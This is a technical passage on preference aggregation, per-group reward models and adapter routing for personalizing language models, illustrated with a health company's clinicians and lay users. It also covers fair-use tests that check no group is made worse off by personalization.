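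On one pair of groups, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Training with a single reward model, built from equal amounts of data from both groups, gave 56% and 52%. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little. In another test, 80% of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted concise ones. Max-min training satisfied both groups, but a review can easily be both positive and concise, so this test doesn't show what happens when preferences are incompatible, as when one group wants the full dosing table included and another wants it left out.

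The max-min objective is an extreme case of a more general rule. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the scores r_i of N people into one score with

(1/α) ln( (1/N) Σ exp(α r_i) )

The number α sets whose scores matter most. As α falls toward minus infinity, the combined score approaches the lowest score, which is what max-min uses. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α rises it approaches the highest score. This rule also produces one reward and one language model.

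Shirali and colleagues raise a serious objection to every rule of this kind except the average. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a group's scores. Subtracting 3 points from every clinician score leaves those gaps unchanged, so the new scores fit the ratings equally well, but it changes which group looks worst off. The table shows the full answer's lead over the short one, first with the short answer set at 0 for both groups and then with 3 points subtracted from the clinicians' scores.

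| α | Short answer at 0 for both groups | Clinicians' scores lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (worst-off) | −0.85 | +2.15 |
| −1 | −0.75 | +0.22 |
| 0 (average) | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.74 |
| Plus infinity (best-off) | +2.20 | −0.80 |

The choice between the answers reverses except at α = 0, even though the ratings are the same. To use max-min sensibly, the company needs a scale on which different groups' scores are comparable. The share of disappointed users is one such scale, and max-min picks the full answer on it. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people extra weight, and they call the choice of rule both a social and a technical question.

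Rules that protect the worst-off are also easy to manipulate. Park and colleagues consider raters who state how strongly they favor each of two answers. All but one split 20 to 80, and the last splits 60 to 40. A rule that takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100% gives 33 to 67. If the last rater claims to split 87 to 13, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is that rater's true preference, no matter how many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect of their ratings on everyone else. That might work with paid contractors, but a health company would struggle to charge its users for their ratings.

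### A reward for each user or cluster

Where behavior is allowed to differ between groups, the company doesn't need to combine the scores. Park and colleagues also propose learning a separate reward for each person. Few people rate enough answers to learn a whole reward from their ratings alone, so the method learns one set of features for everyone and a short list of weights on those features for each person. With 4,096 inputs, 16 shared features and 1,000 users, linear rewards would need about 82,000 numbers, compared with 4.1 million if each user had a separate weight for every input. The method assumes that people's tastes are varied enough for their ratings to reveal all 16 features.

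A language model for each user would still be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose sorting users into clusters and training one model per cluster. Their theorem describes how adding clusters makes the people in each one more alike but leaves each reward model with less data to learn from.

The experiments so far are small. Park and colleagues used the five most active raters in a public dataset of summaries, with 5,373 comparisons from each. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both personal and clustered rewards predicted the raters' choices significantly better than a pooled reward. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped 21 raters from the same dataset into two clusters and used a much smaller model. The pooled reward was right 52.1% of the time and the clustered rewards 53.2% and 52.7%.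 All three barely beat guessing, so this test is weak evidence on whether clustering helps.

Clusters based on ratings may not match professions. Most votes for full dosage detail come from lay users. If they want detail consistently, clustering will put them with the clinicians, whose version of the model will serve them better than a "lay" version would. But clustering would also group people who dislike reading about vaccine side effects, and the company has already decided not to act on that preference. Someone therefore has to check what each cluster wants before training a model to provide it.

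### Shared features for small groups

Max-min training has trouble with small groups, which most need it, because their reward models have little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, keep the max-min objective and the single language model but change how the rewards are learned. All groups share a layer of features trained on everyone's ratings, and each group adds a small "head", a set of weights for how much that group values each feature. For the health company, the shared features might include clarity and correctness, while the heads would differ in the weight they give to detail. The method requires a group label for each rater, which clustering can supply.

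Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the total number of ratings, rather than the number from the group itself. For clinicians who write in other languages, the bound would then depend on 100,000 ratings instead of 3,000, making it nearly six times smaller. This seems too optimistic, because if the company had no ratings from those clinicians, it could not learn how to weight the features for them from any number of lay ratings. Park and colleagues' bound for a similar design includes a term that depends on each person's own ratings, which is more plausible.

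The experiments used two tasks, writing film reviews and solving school mathematics problems. In each task, the majority and minority shared one preference and differed on another. The table shows how well the final model satisfied the minority.

| Minority's share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
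| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing features helped at every minority size tested on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only when the minority made up 10% or less, and did some harm above that. This is probably because a larger minority has enough data of its own, and shared features then pull its reward toward the majority's. The separate rewards' scores on mathematics also fluctuate as the minority grows, so chance in training probably explains part of the pattern. Clinicians give 10% of the company's ratings, close to where the advantage disappeared, so the company would have to test both designs.

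### Matching the split of votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models without using groups or rater identities. It weights the models so that, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer matches the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share. On dosage detail, one reward model with weight 0.36 that prefers the full answer and another with weight 0.64 that prefers the short one would match the company's users perfectly. Like multicalibration, this method requires predicted shares to match real ones, but it checks each pair of answers instead of each group.

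The method needs several people's votes on each pair, which many companies don't collect. Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally hard, even for a single prompt. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close, with its size proportional to 1/ε for an error of ε. In practice they train one reward model, train the next on the errors that remain, adjust the weights, and repeat.

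On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that always predicts the majority preference, and the gains tapered off after about six. But that benchmark is easy to beat. On the dosage pair, a majority-only reward has an error of 0.36², or about 0.13, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that predicts a 36% chance has none. Several reward models are useful mainly because each can train a language model with a coherent point of view.

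Those points of view may not belong to any real group. Suppose 36% of users want detail about dosage and 36% want detail about diet. We can't tell from the votes whether these are the same people, so a reward model could combine the two preferences even if no group holds both. The model can also miss small groups. If only the 3% of users who are clinicians writing in other languages prefer one response in a pair, ignoring them adds just 0.0009 to the squared error on that pair.

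Halpern and colleagues also worry about reward models that represent extreme views, and prove that one can remove the worst outliers with a limited loss of accuracy. This guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. In one of their datasets, only 63% of raters sided with the majority on average, so even the best single reward model disagrees with raters at least 37% of the time. Their definition of an outlier is then so loose that removing outliers either changes nothing or comes with a guarantee worse than predicting 50% every time.

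The company would end up with several language models and would have to decide which one each user gets. Picking one at random in proportion to the weights would reproduce the population's split, but would often give people the answer they don't want. Everyone would get the full answer 36% of the time, which would disappoint 61% of clinicians, 44% of lay users and 46% of users overall. Giving everyone the short answer would disappoint only 36% of users. The models are more useful if people can choose between them, or if the assistant shows answers from more than one.

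### Minorities within a group

Each method needs different information, and each treats people who disagree with their own group differently.

| Method | What it needs to know | Language models | Clinicians who want the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | Nothing about raters | One | Get it, because lay users outvote the other clinicians |
| Max-min | Which ratings share a rater, and how many groups there are | One | Count only as part of their group's average |
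| Reward per user | Many ratings from each person | One per user, or one if combined | Have a reward of their own |
| Reward per cluster | Which ratings share a rater | One per cluster | May join lay users in another cluster |
| Shared features with group heads | Each rater's group | One | Count only as part of their group's average |
| Pairwise calibration | Several votes on each pair | Several | Add to the weight for short answers, but nothing identifies them |

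Since the health company knows many users' professions, it could use shared features to train one adapter on the scores from the clinicians' head and another on the scores from the lay users' head. Mukherjee and colleagues instead trained one language model to satisfy the worst-off group. Both of the company's adapters would need the same separate reward for accuracy and hard limits, which no group's ratings could change.

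Each head still learns its group's average preferences, so users who differ from their group would get responses that suit them less well. Both adapters should therefore change the level of detail when a user asks.

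## Training the adapters and routing users to them

The health company could train one adapter on each group's scores and write a rule that assigns users to adapters. Or it could train several adapters and a router together, so that training determines which users get which adapter. CuMA takes the second approach, and its router uses a sentence about the user as well as the text. CuMA's experiments also test fairly directly whether people with conflicting values need separate weights at all.

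### Conflicting groups and shared weights

Sun and colleagues argue that groups with conflicting values pull shared weights in opposite directions. In the dosage example, if a single number in the model sets p, the predicted chance that a user prefers the full answer, clinicians' ratings push p up toward 90% and lay users' ratings push it down toward 30%. Each group's push is its share of the ratings times the distance between its percentage and p. At p = 36%, clinicians push up by 0.1 × 0.54 and lay users push down by 0.9 × 0.06. Both products equal 0.054, so training stops there, with p still 54 points too low for clinicians.

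Sun and colleagues prove a related result about answers that vary along a continuous scale. Two groups' answers form two bell curves, and the model can produce only one. The best fit is then centered on the weighted average of the two groups, which they call mean collapse. If the groups are equally large and their centers are δ standard deviations apart, the average answer is roughly this many times as common in the data as a typical answer from either group:

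2 × e^(−δ²/8)

At δ = 6 this is about 2%, so almost nobody gives the model's answer. But at δ = 2 or less the two curves merge into a single peak and the average is the most common answer, so the argument applies only to groups that are far apart.

It also assumes a model much more limited than a real language model, which can give two opposite answers a 50% chance each and can read the user's profile in its prompt. Experiments are needed to determine whether conflicting groups actually make shared weights worse for each other.

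### How CuMA routes a request

CuMA encodes the sentence about the user as a list of 1,024 numbers, e. For each token (a word or piece of a word) and at each layer, the router joins this list to h, the model's internal representation of the text so far. It then computes a score for each of the eight adapters:

s = W_r [h, e]

W_r stands for the router's learned weights, though in the experiments a small two-layer network does this job. The router keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1:

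g_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over the top k), and g_i = 0 for every other adapter

CuMA uses the two adapters with the highest scores (k = 2). If those scores are 2 and 1, the adapters get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model adds the weighted sum of their changes to its own output.

The adapters start out random, and nobody assigns them to groups. During training, each person's answers change the adapters the router picked for that person, and a penalty discourages the router from sending everybody to the same few. When Sun and colleagues averaged the routing weights by country after training, they found that countries sociologists often class together, such as those with a Confucian tradition, used similar adapters. But an auditor has no single "Thai adapter" to examine, because a Thai user's answer comes from pairs of adapters that can change from one word to the next and that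 people elsewhere also use.

The largest of the three datasets is a sample of 500,000 World Values Survey answers from 65 countries. Community Alignment has 192,137 comparisons of chatbot replies, made by people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, and PRISM has 27,111, made by people in 75 countries. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a survey answer or which of four replies a person chose, with Qwen3-8B as the base model.

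| Method | Share of weights trained | What the router reads | World Values Survey | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 0% | No router | 34.9% | 32.8% |
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37% | No router | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| All weights retrained | 100% | No router | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| HydraLoRA, an earlier mix of adapters | 2.31% | Text | 45.4% | 52.8% |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | Text and profile | 49.0% | 55.4% |
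| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | Text and profile | 50.6% | 57.2% |

### What the comparison isolates

CuMA beats a single adapter by more than 10 points on the survey, but it also trains about 11 times as many weights. The extra weights can't fully explain the gain, because the smaller CuMA beats both the model with every weight retrained and HydraLoRA, which also trains more weights than the smaller CuMA. The user's profile doesn't give CuMA a hidden advantage either, because the training prompts include it as text, so a router that reads only the text can still detect that the user is a 55-year-old Buddhist.

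The most informative test removed the profile from the input to CuMA's router and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy on the survey fell from 50.6% to 47.1%, so about a third of CuMA's lead over a single adapter comes from giving the router the profile directly. The rest comes from having several adapters, more trainable weights and a router that takes the text as input.

The experiments have no baseline that uses a fixed rule to assign each group, such as a country or region, its own adapter. They support using several adapters with a router that uses information about the user, but they don't show whether the health company would do as well with two adapters and a one-line rule, which would be much easier to test and explain.

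CuMA also did well at writing answers, as judged by GPT-4o. One version was trained with rewards from GPT-4o as well, which would inflate its result. The version trained on people's choices instead still beat the base model's answers 77.5% of the time on Community Alignment, compared with 71.5% for HydraLoRA.

A more serious problem is that none of the judges was the user. GPT-4o judged which answer suited a person with the given profile, and five human experts checked 100 cases by comparing the answers with the World Values Survey's description of the user's culture. An answer that played to a stereotype of Thai Buddhists could therefore have satisfied all of them. GPT-4o matched people's real choices 83% of the time on Community Alignment, which makes stereotyping less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

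Sun and colleagues also checked whether different groups use the same adapters when the right answer doesn't depend on who asks. Groups shared 76.4% of the adapters they used on school mathematics problems, but only 18.2% on survey questions about values. The survey figure is no higher than chance, since picking two of the eight adapters at random for each group would give an overlap of 18% to 25%, depending on how it is counted. The mathematics figure is worrying because nearly a quarter of the adapters used still depended on who was asking. The overlap figures don't show whether every group got the same answer.

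### One adapter or a mix

When the health company trains a clinicians' adapter by itself, it trains Wx + BAx, with the adapter at full strength. A router that gives this adapter a weight of 0.7 produces Wx + 0.7BAx, a model that nobody trained or tested. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with hard routing, which applies exactly one adapter at full strength. Choosing a single adapter gives training no useful gradient, so the router picks one adapter when it runs but learns as if it had weighted the adapters by their underlying probabilities.

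They trained five adapters separately, one each for mathematics, common sense, medical exams, reading and grammar, then compared ways of combining them. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights.

| How the model applies the adapters | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One per token, at a weight below 1 | 65.7% | 77.7% |
| Two per token, with weights that add up to 1 | 70.8% | 78.3% |
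| One per token, at full strength | 72.1% | 79.8% |
| One per prompt, at full strength | 72.8% | 79.9% |

Using the adapters at full strength performed best in both model sizes, even though the two methods with partial weights also retrained the adapters to compensate for the scaling. The margin over a properly weighted pair was small, especially in the larger model.

CuMA also found that wide mixes perform worse. When Sun and colleagues let all eight adapters contribute to every answer, survey accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.1%. A mix of all the adapters behaves rather like the single shared model they were supposed to replace.

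A router that is meant to mix can also stop mixing by itself. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ReMix*, measure this with the effective number of adapters:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective number of adapters depends on how evenly the router weights them. Two adapters with equal weights count as 2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.2. Qiu and colleagues tracked this number in MixLoRA, a popular eight-adapter system, during training on mathematics. In the worst case at each step, it fell from about 4 at the start to 1 by step 1,000 and never recovered. Part of the cause is present before training, since Qiu and colleagues prove that randomly initialized routers already tend to concentrate weight on one or two adapters. An adapter with a tiny weight receives only a tiny training signal, so it has little chance to catch up.

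The dominant adapter can differ from one input to the next, and for separate tuning it matters whether it differs between groups. If clinicians' requests give nearly all the weight to one adapter and lay users' requests to another, the router has arrived at hard routing, which does no harm. If the same adapter dominates for everybody, the minority is back to using the majority's model, and the company is paying for adapters that do nothing. A balancing penalty like CuMA's works against that second outcome. The company should look at the weights for each group, because an average over all users doesn't distinguish the two cases.

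Qiu and colleagues address this by giving every chosen adapter the same fixed weight, so the router has to learn by trial and error. It tries several selections of adapters for each training example, and training makes the selections with below-average loss more likely. This method averaged 60.8% on tests of mathematics, code and science, against 57.4% for MixLoRA and 58.0% for the best single adapter. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 56.2% with one active adapter to 64.2% with four, while a single adapter as large as those four together reached 59.2%.

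This seems to contradict Molavi and colleagues, who got their best results with one adapter. The difference is probably that their adapters each learned to work alone, while the ones in *ReMix* learned together and could divide the work. A company that trains an adapter for each group separately should therefore route to one at a time. It would also have far fewer versions to test. Two adapters with hard routing produce two versions, plus the generic model. CuMA's eight adapters can form 28 pairs at every layer, and each pair can be mixed in any proportion.

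### Per user, per request or per token

In the simplest system in Molavi and colleagues' table, a small text classifier identifies the prompt's subject and switches on the matching adapter for the whole answer. The classifier identified the subject correctly 99.7% of the time, and routing token by token did no better.

Token-level routing helped only when a prompt mixed subjects. Molavi and colleagues put a mathematics problem and a yes-or-no reading question in one prompt. With one adapter for the whole prompt, the model answered 61.6% of the mathematics problems and 63.9% of the reading questions correctly. When an adapter was chosen at every token, it scored 59.0% on mathematics and 73.0% on reading.

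Health questions mix roles in a similar way. A nurse may ask about a patient's dose and mention that she has been having chest pains herself. She needs one coherent reply with the same honesty and concern throughout, which is harder to guarantee if the router changes adapters mid-sentence. Splitting the message into two questions and routing each separately would be safer.

If a company routes by user and the router misclassifies 5% of them, those people get the wrong version every time and have nothing to compare it with, whereas misclassifying 5% of requests gives most people a poor answer only now and then. If the company routes by account, it should show users which version they have and let them switch.

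### Borrowing adapters from a large pool

Some requests won't match any adapter. Dhasade and colleagues tested this case with 48 adapters, each trained for one task. When the pool included the adapter for the task, their router scored 101.2% of what that adapter achieves alone. When they removed it, the router reached 88.4% of that adapter's score by mixing the three nearest adapters, compared with 81.8% when it used only the nearest, so mixing seems most useful when no single adapter fits. With a pool of 1,567 adapters that strangers had published online, the router reached 85.7%.

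These percentages compare borrowed adapters with the ideal one, so they don't show whether borrowing beats using no adapter. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the 7-billion-weight base model scored 39.3% without an adapter, and five of the seven routing methods tested scored lower, by up to 3 points. On a test of general knowledge, all seven beat the base model by at least 12 points. A poorly chosen adapter can therefore be worse than none, and it is hard to predict where this will happen.

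### From tasks to values

Apart from CuMA, all these systems route by task, and a request's wording reveals the task far more often than it reveals the asker's profession or values. Tasks also have right answers, so Dhasade and colleagues could pick the best adapter for each task by scoring candidates on at most 200 examples. The health company could score its adapters by users' ratings, but the highest-rated one might be the adapter that leaves out side effects. Misrouting by task is also easier to notice, because a translation adapter given a mathematics problem will often fail visibly, while a lay user sent to the clinicians' adapter sees a fluent, confident answer meant for clinicians.

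D Souza and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong adapter can amplify biases, and they call for testing across groups of users. Their experiments, like those of Molavi, Dhasade and Qiu, measure only task performance. None of the four studies shows whether a model keeps a principle, such as honesty about weak evidence, when it switches from one adapter to another.

The router's weights don't show what an adapter values either. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models made of 20 small scorers and a router. The weights showed which prompts each scorer received but not how it scored the answers. On the prompts where a scorer had the most weight, it gave the higher score to the same answer as the whole model 78% of the time. Agreement was 93% on the examples where the scorer contributed most to the decision, measured as its weight times the gap between its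 scores for the two answers. If the health company wants to know what its clinicians' adapter values, it has to read pairs of answers in which the adapter made a difference, not just a list of the questions it received.

### Personal value profiles

Profession and nationality are rough guides to what a person values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) instead used Americans' own answers to a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, among them tradition, achievement and caring for others. From 959 respondents, the researchers chose 152 with very different priorities and had Llama-3.1-8B advise each of them on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict.

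The system first asks a language model how relevant each value is to the question, scored 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies that by how much the user cares about the value, relative to the user's own average, and keeps the two highest products. Suppose someone asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home:

| Value | Importance to the user | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
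| Making one's own choices | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Tradition | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Caring for those close to one | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wealth and power | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The advice would then lean toward independence and tradition. If no value is relevant, as in a purely factual question, the system does not adjust the model.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared three ways of applying the two chosen values. The first names the values in the prompt, along with relevant values that matter little to the user. The second, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers for each value to the model's internal representations as it writes. The third trains one LoRA adapter per value and adds the two that apply. GPT-4o scored the logic, and GPT-4o-mini identified the values in the advice. The match in the table is the rank correlation between those values and the user's priorities, where 1 means the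 same order and 0 means no relation.

| What the model gets | Match with the user's values | Logic, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| The relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
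| Adapters and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost useless in this study, but that doesn't contradict CuMA's results. Everyone in the study lived in the United States, and country probably accounts for much of what a profile reveals in a worldwide survey. CuMA was also trained on answers from hundreds of thousands of people, while this model relied only on its existing associations with groups such as older Republican women.

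A prompt with the right values did as well as the adapters alone and kept the logic slightly better. Combining the two clearly gave the best match, but people may barely notice the improvement. When 51 volunteers rated how strongly the advice expressed the chosen values, the prompt raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. They did not rate the adapters' advice for values. The gains were also uneven, and users who care most about power, status and achievement got the poorest match under every method, perhaps because the model's earlier training favors kindness and caution.

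The study measured whether advice reflected a person's values, not whether it was good for them. The method would suit the health company for questions like the one about the care home, but the company should not use it to decide whether to mention a drug's side effects.

### Declared or inferred membership

A router can choose an adapter based on what users say about themselves or what it infers from their writing. CuMA depends on user profiles, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may be missing, wrong or unavailable for privacy reasons. Users may also lie about themselves to get a less cautious version of the model. Inference can cover every user, and ChatGPT uses it to estimate whether someone is under 18, but it makes mistakes that users may never discover. The error rate a company can accept depends on how much the adapter helps and how much harm a mistake does.

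### The cost of misrouting

Suppose the company scores answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over all requests, the clinicians' adapter is 0.10 better than the generic model for clinicians and 0.30 worse for lay users, who find it hard to follow and too sparing with warnings. If m is the share of people sent to the adapter who shouldn't be there, the average effect on those sent is

0.10 × (1 − m) − 0.30 × m = 0.10 − 0.40m

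This is positive only when m is below 25%. For any gain G and loss L, the limit is G / (G + L).

When only 10% of users are clinicians, a router that is right 95% of the time still sends many lay users to the clinicians' adapter. Of every 1,000 users, it sends 95 of the 100 clinicians to the adapter, along with 45 of the 900 lay users. Lay users are therefore 45 of the 140 people who get the adapter, or 32%. The clinicians gain 9.5 points in total and the lay users lose 13.5, so the company would have done better to give everyone the generic model.

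The smaller the group, the larger the share of people sent to its adapter by mistake. If the adapter were for pharmacists and they made up 3% of users, 63% of the people the same router sent to it would not be pharmacists. To break even on clinicians while still identifying 95% of them, the router would have to classify at least 96.5% of lay users correctly.

The result also depends on the ratio of gain to loss, which the company should measure. On dosage detail alone, the full answer cuts the share of disappointed clinicians from 90% to 10% and raises the share of disappointed lay users from 30% to 70%. The gain is 0.80 and the loss is 0.40, so the limit on m is 67%, and the 95% router gives a clear net benefit. A lot of misrouting is acceptable for an adapter that changes only the level of detail, but not for one that also drops warnings. An average is a poor guide in the second case, because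 slightly better answers for 95 clinicians don't make up for one lay user's overdose.

### Falling back to the generic model

The company can give people the generic model when the router's guess is uncertain, and send a person to the clinicians' adapter only when the expected gain is positive. If a correct guess gains 0.10 and a wrong one loses 0.30, the chance that the person is a clinician must be above 75%.

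Suppose this stricter rule correctly routes only 70% of clinicians but misroutes just 1% of lay users. The table compares it with the original router and with a rule that uses only verified accounts, which 40% of clinicians have.

| Rule, per 1,000 users | Clinicians sent | Lay users sent | Share sent wrongly | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, no fallback | 95 | 45 | 32% | −4.0 |
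| Fallback when unsure | 70 | 9 | 11% | +4.3 |
| Verified accounts only | 40 | 0 | 0% | +4.0 |
| Perfect router | 100 | 0 | 0% | +10.0 |

The fallback turns a net loss into a gain even though it misses 30 clinicians, because they still get the generic model and are no worse off than before. Verification does nearly as well without guessing, and it harms no lay user. A company could start with verification and add inference later if it proved accurate enough.

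The 75% rule works only if the router's probabilities are accurate within each group. If the router tends to mistake formal Portuguese for clinical language, a stated probability of 80% might really be 50% for Portuguese speakers, and they would make up most of the misrouted users. The multicalibration checks described earlier are well suited to this problem because the company can verify the professions of a sample of users.

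Many routers cannot choose the generic model. CuMA's weights always add up to 1, so two adapters change every answer. Molavi and colleagues suggest adding a route that bypasses all the adapters but have not built one. In a system like CuMA, a designer could add a ninth adapter fixed at zero, which would leave the base model unchanged whenever the router gave it all the weight, but training would have to reward the router for using it. If the router is trained only on people with complete profiles, it gets no examples of the users the fallback is meant for, so the company should hide the profile in some of the training examples.

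## Testing that no group is made worse off

The routing example assumed that the clinicians' adapter was 0.10 better than the generic model for clinicians and 0.30 worse for lay users. The company has to measure these differences separately for each group, because a change can raise the average score and still give some people worse answers.

### Two conditions for each group

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, define what people should get in return for telling a model which group they belong to. They call it fair use. If L_g(h) is the loss of version h among members of group g, h_g is the version made for that group, and h_0 is the generic model, fair use requires two things of every group:

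- Rationality: L_g(h_g) ≤ L_g(h_0). The group does at least as well with its own version as with the generic model.
- Envy-freeness: L_g(h_g) ≤ L_g(h_g′) for every other group g′. The group would not do better with a version made for someone else.

Suppose the health company trains four adapters and finds these shares of disappointed users:

| Group | Generic model | Own version | Best version made for another group |
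|---|---|---|---|
| Lay English speakers | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| Lay speakers of other languages | 34% | 30% | 31% |
| English-speaking clinicians | 45% | 25% | 33% |
| Other clinicians | 45% | 38% | 30% |

Every group does better with its own version than with the generic model, so a company that checked only rationality would find no problem. But clinicians who write in other languages would do better with the English-speaking clinicians' version, probably because their own adapter learned from only 3,000 ratings. The company should give them that version instead.

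Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, had already required separately trained classifiers to meet both conditions. They were thinking of medicine, where doctors have a duty to do the best for each patient and a duty to do no harm. Making groups equal can fail to serve either duty.

### Honest answers about group membership

When a router relies on what users say about themselves, someone who doesn't state their group gets the generic model, and someone who lies gets another group's version. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that if both conditions hold, telling the truth gives a person the lowest expected loss.

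When the conditions fail, people have a reason to misreport their group. In one case study, a model that used sex and race predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. Adding those attributes lowered the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". The model's error for men in the "other" category would have fallen by 5.6 points if they had reported any other race.

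The result about honesty holds only for the average member of a group. Lay users on average prefer the short dosage answer, so the lay version can pass both tests. The 30% who want full detail know they want it, and they can still get it by claiming to be clinicians. A switch for dosage detail would remove their reason to lie. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat fair use as a minimum safeguard and warn against using it as a "rubber stamp for consent".

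### How an average gain can hide a loss

Their best-known example is a model that screens for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained it with and without each patient's age group and sex, and compared the errors on the training data:

| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
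| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The overall error fell by a point, but women over 60 and men under 30 got worse predictions because they disclosed their age and sex. The losses were only about three extra errors among the older women and one or two among the younger men, so this table alone can't show that the harm is real.

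The most likely cause is that the model was too simple. It added an adjustment for each patient's age to another for their sex. Suriyakumar and colleagues use 101 invented patients to show how this can go wrong. Young men and old women have the disease, while young women and old men don't. A generic model that always predicts "no disease" makes 50 errors. The best model with additive adjustments makes only 24, but all of them are on young women, whom the generic model classified correctly. The health company would take the same risk if it served Portuguese-speaking clinicians by combining an adapter for clinicians with an adapter for other languages in the same additive way.

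Choosing between candidate models by their average score can also shortchange a group. In another invented case, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests:

| Model | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| With the first test | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| With the second test | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A developer who wants the lowest total picks the first test, and group A gains nothing from it. The same can happen when the health company uses the average rating to choose an adapter's rank or decide when to stop training it.

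Other losses occur because training optimizes the model for a stand-in for the real goal. A classifier may learn from a smooth penalty that a single extreme case can distort, and an adapter learns from a reward model's scores, which are estimates of what users want. Small samples can also misrepresent a group, and a group can change after the company has collected its data. For example, an adapter trained mostly on hospital doctors' ratings might serve clinicians worse once thousands of school nurses sign up.

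### Results on clinical data

Suriyakumar and colleagues measured how common such losses are in six clinical datasets. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of model, and with each kind they used the group attributes in three ways: as separate adjustments, as one adjustment per combination of attributes, and to train a separate model for each group. They kept a fifth of the patients for testing.

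Logistic regression with separate adjustments, the standard approach in medicine, produced a statistically significant violation in error rate for at least one group on four of the six datasets. It produced violations on five of the six when judged by how well the model ranked patients and how reliable its probabilities were. These counts deserve some caution because the researchers used a 10% significance level, which allows a fair number of chance findings, and the smallest dataset had only 181 patients, leaving about nine people per group in its test set.

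Separate models produced larger gains and larger harms. On held-out apnea patients, they lowered the overall error by 7 points and one group's error by 21.7 points, but raised another group's by 7.8 points. On one of the heart datasets, they lowered the overall error by 2.2 points and left no group noticeably worse off than with the generic model. No method avoided violations everywhere, and fixing one group's violation sometimes created another. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for harm is the most reliable way to avoid it.

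### Running the comparisons

The health company needs requests from people whose ratings it did not use for training. For each request, it generates answers with the adapter for the user's group, with every other adapter and with the generic model, then scores them all. With four groups and four adapters, it compares each group's own adapter with the generic model (4 comparisons) and with the other three adapters (4 × 3 = 12 comparisons). If it had only two adapters, one for clinicians and one for lay users, it should still test all four groups, but it would need only 8 comparisons, because each group's adapter would have only the generic model and one other adapter to be compared with.

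Each comparison starts from the assumption that the group's own version does no harm:

H₀: L_g(h_g) − L_g(h_0) ≤ 0

The alternative hypothesis is that the difference is greater than zero, so rejecting H₀ means the company has found harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the test this way, but their printed formula has the two losses in the opposite order, so rejecting H₀ would mean the group had gained. For the comparisons between groups, h_g′ replaces h_0.

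Ustun and colleagues use an exact McNemar test, which counts only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests from clinicians, and both versions get the same result on 900. If the versions are equally good, each should do better on about half of the other 100. There would be only about a 3% chance that the generic model does better on 60 or more, so that result would normally count as evidence that tuning made results worse for clinicians.

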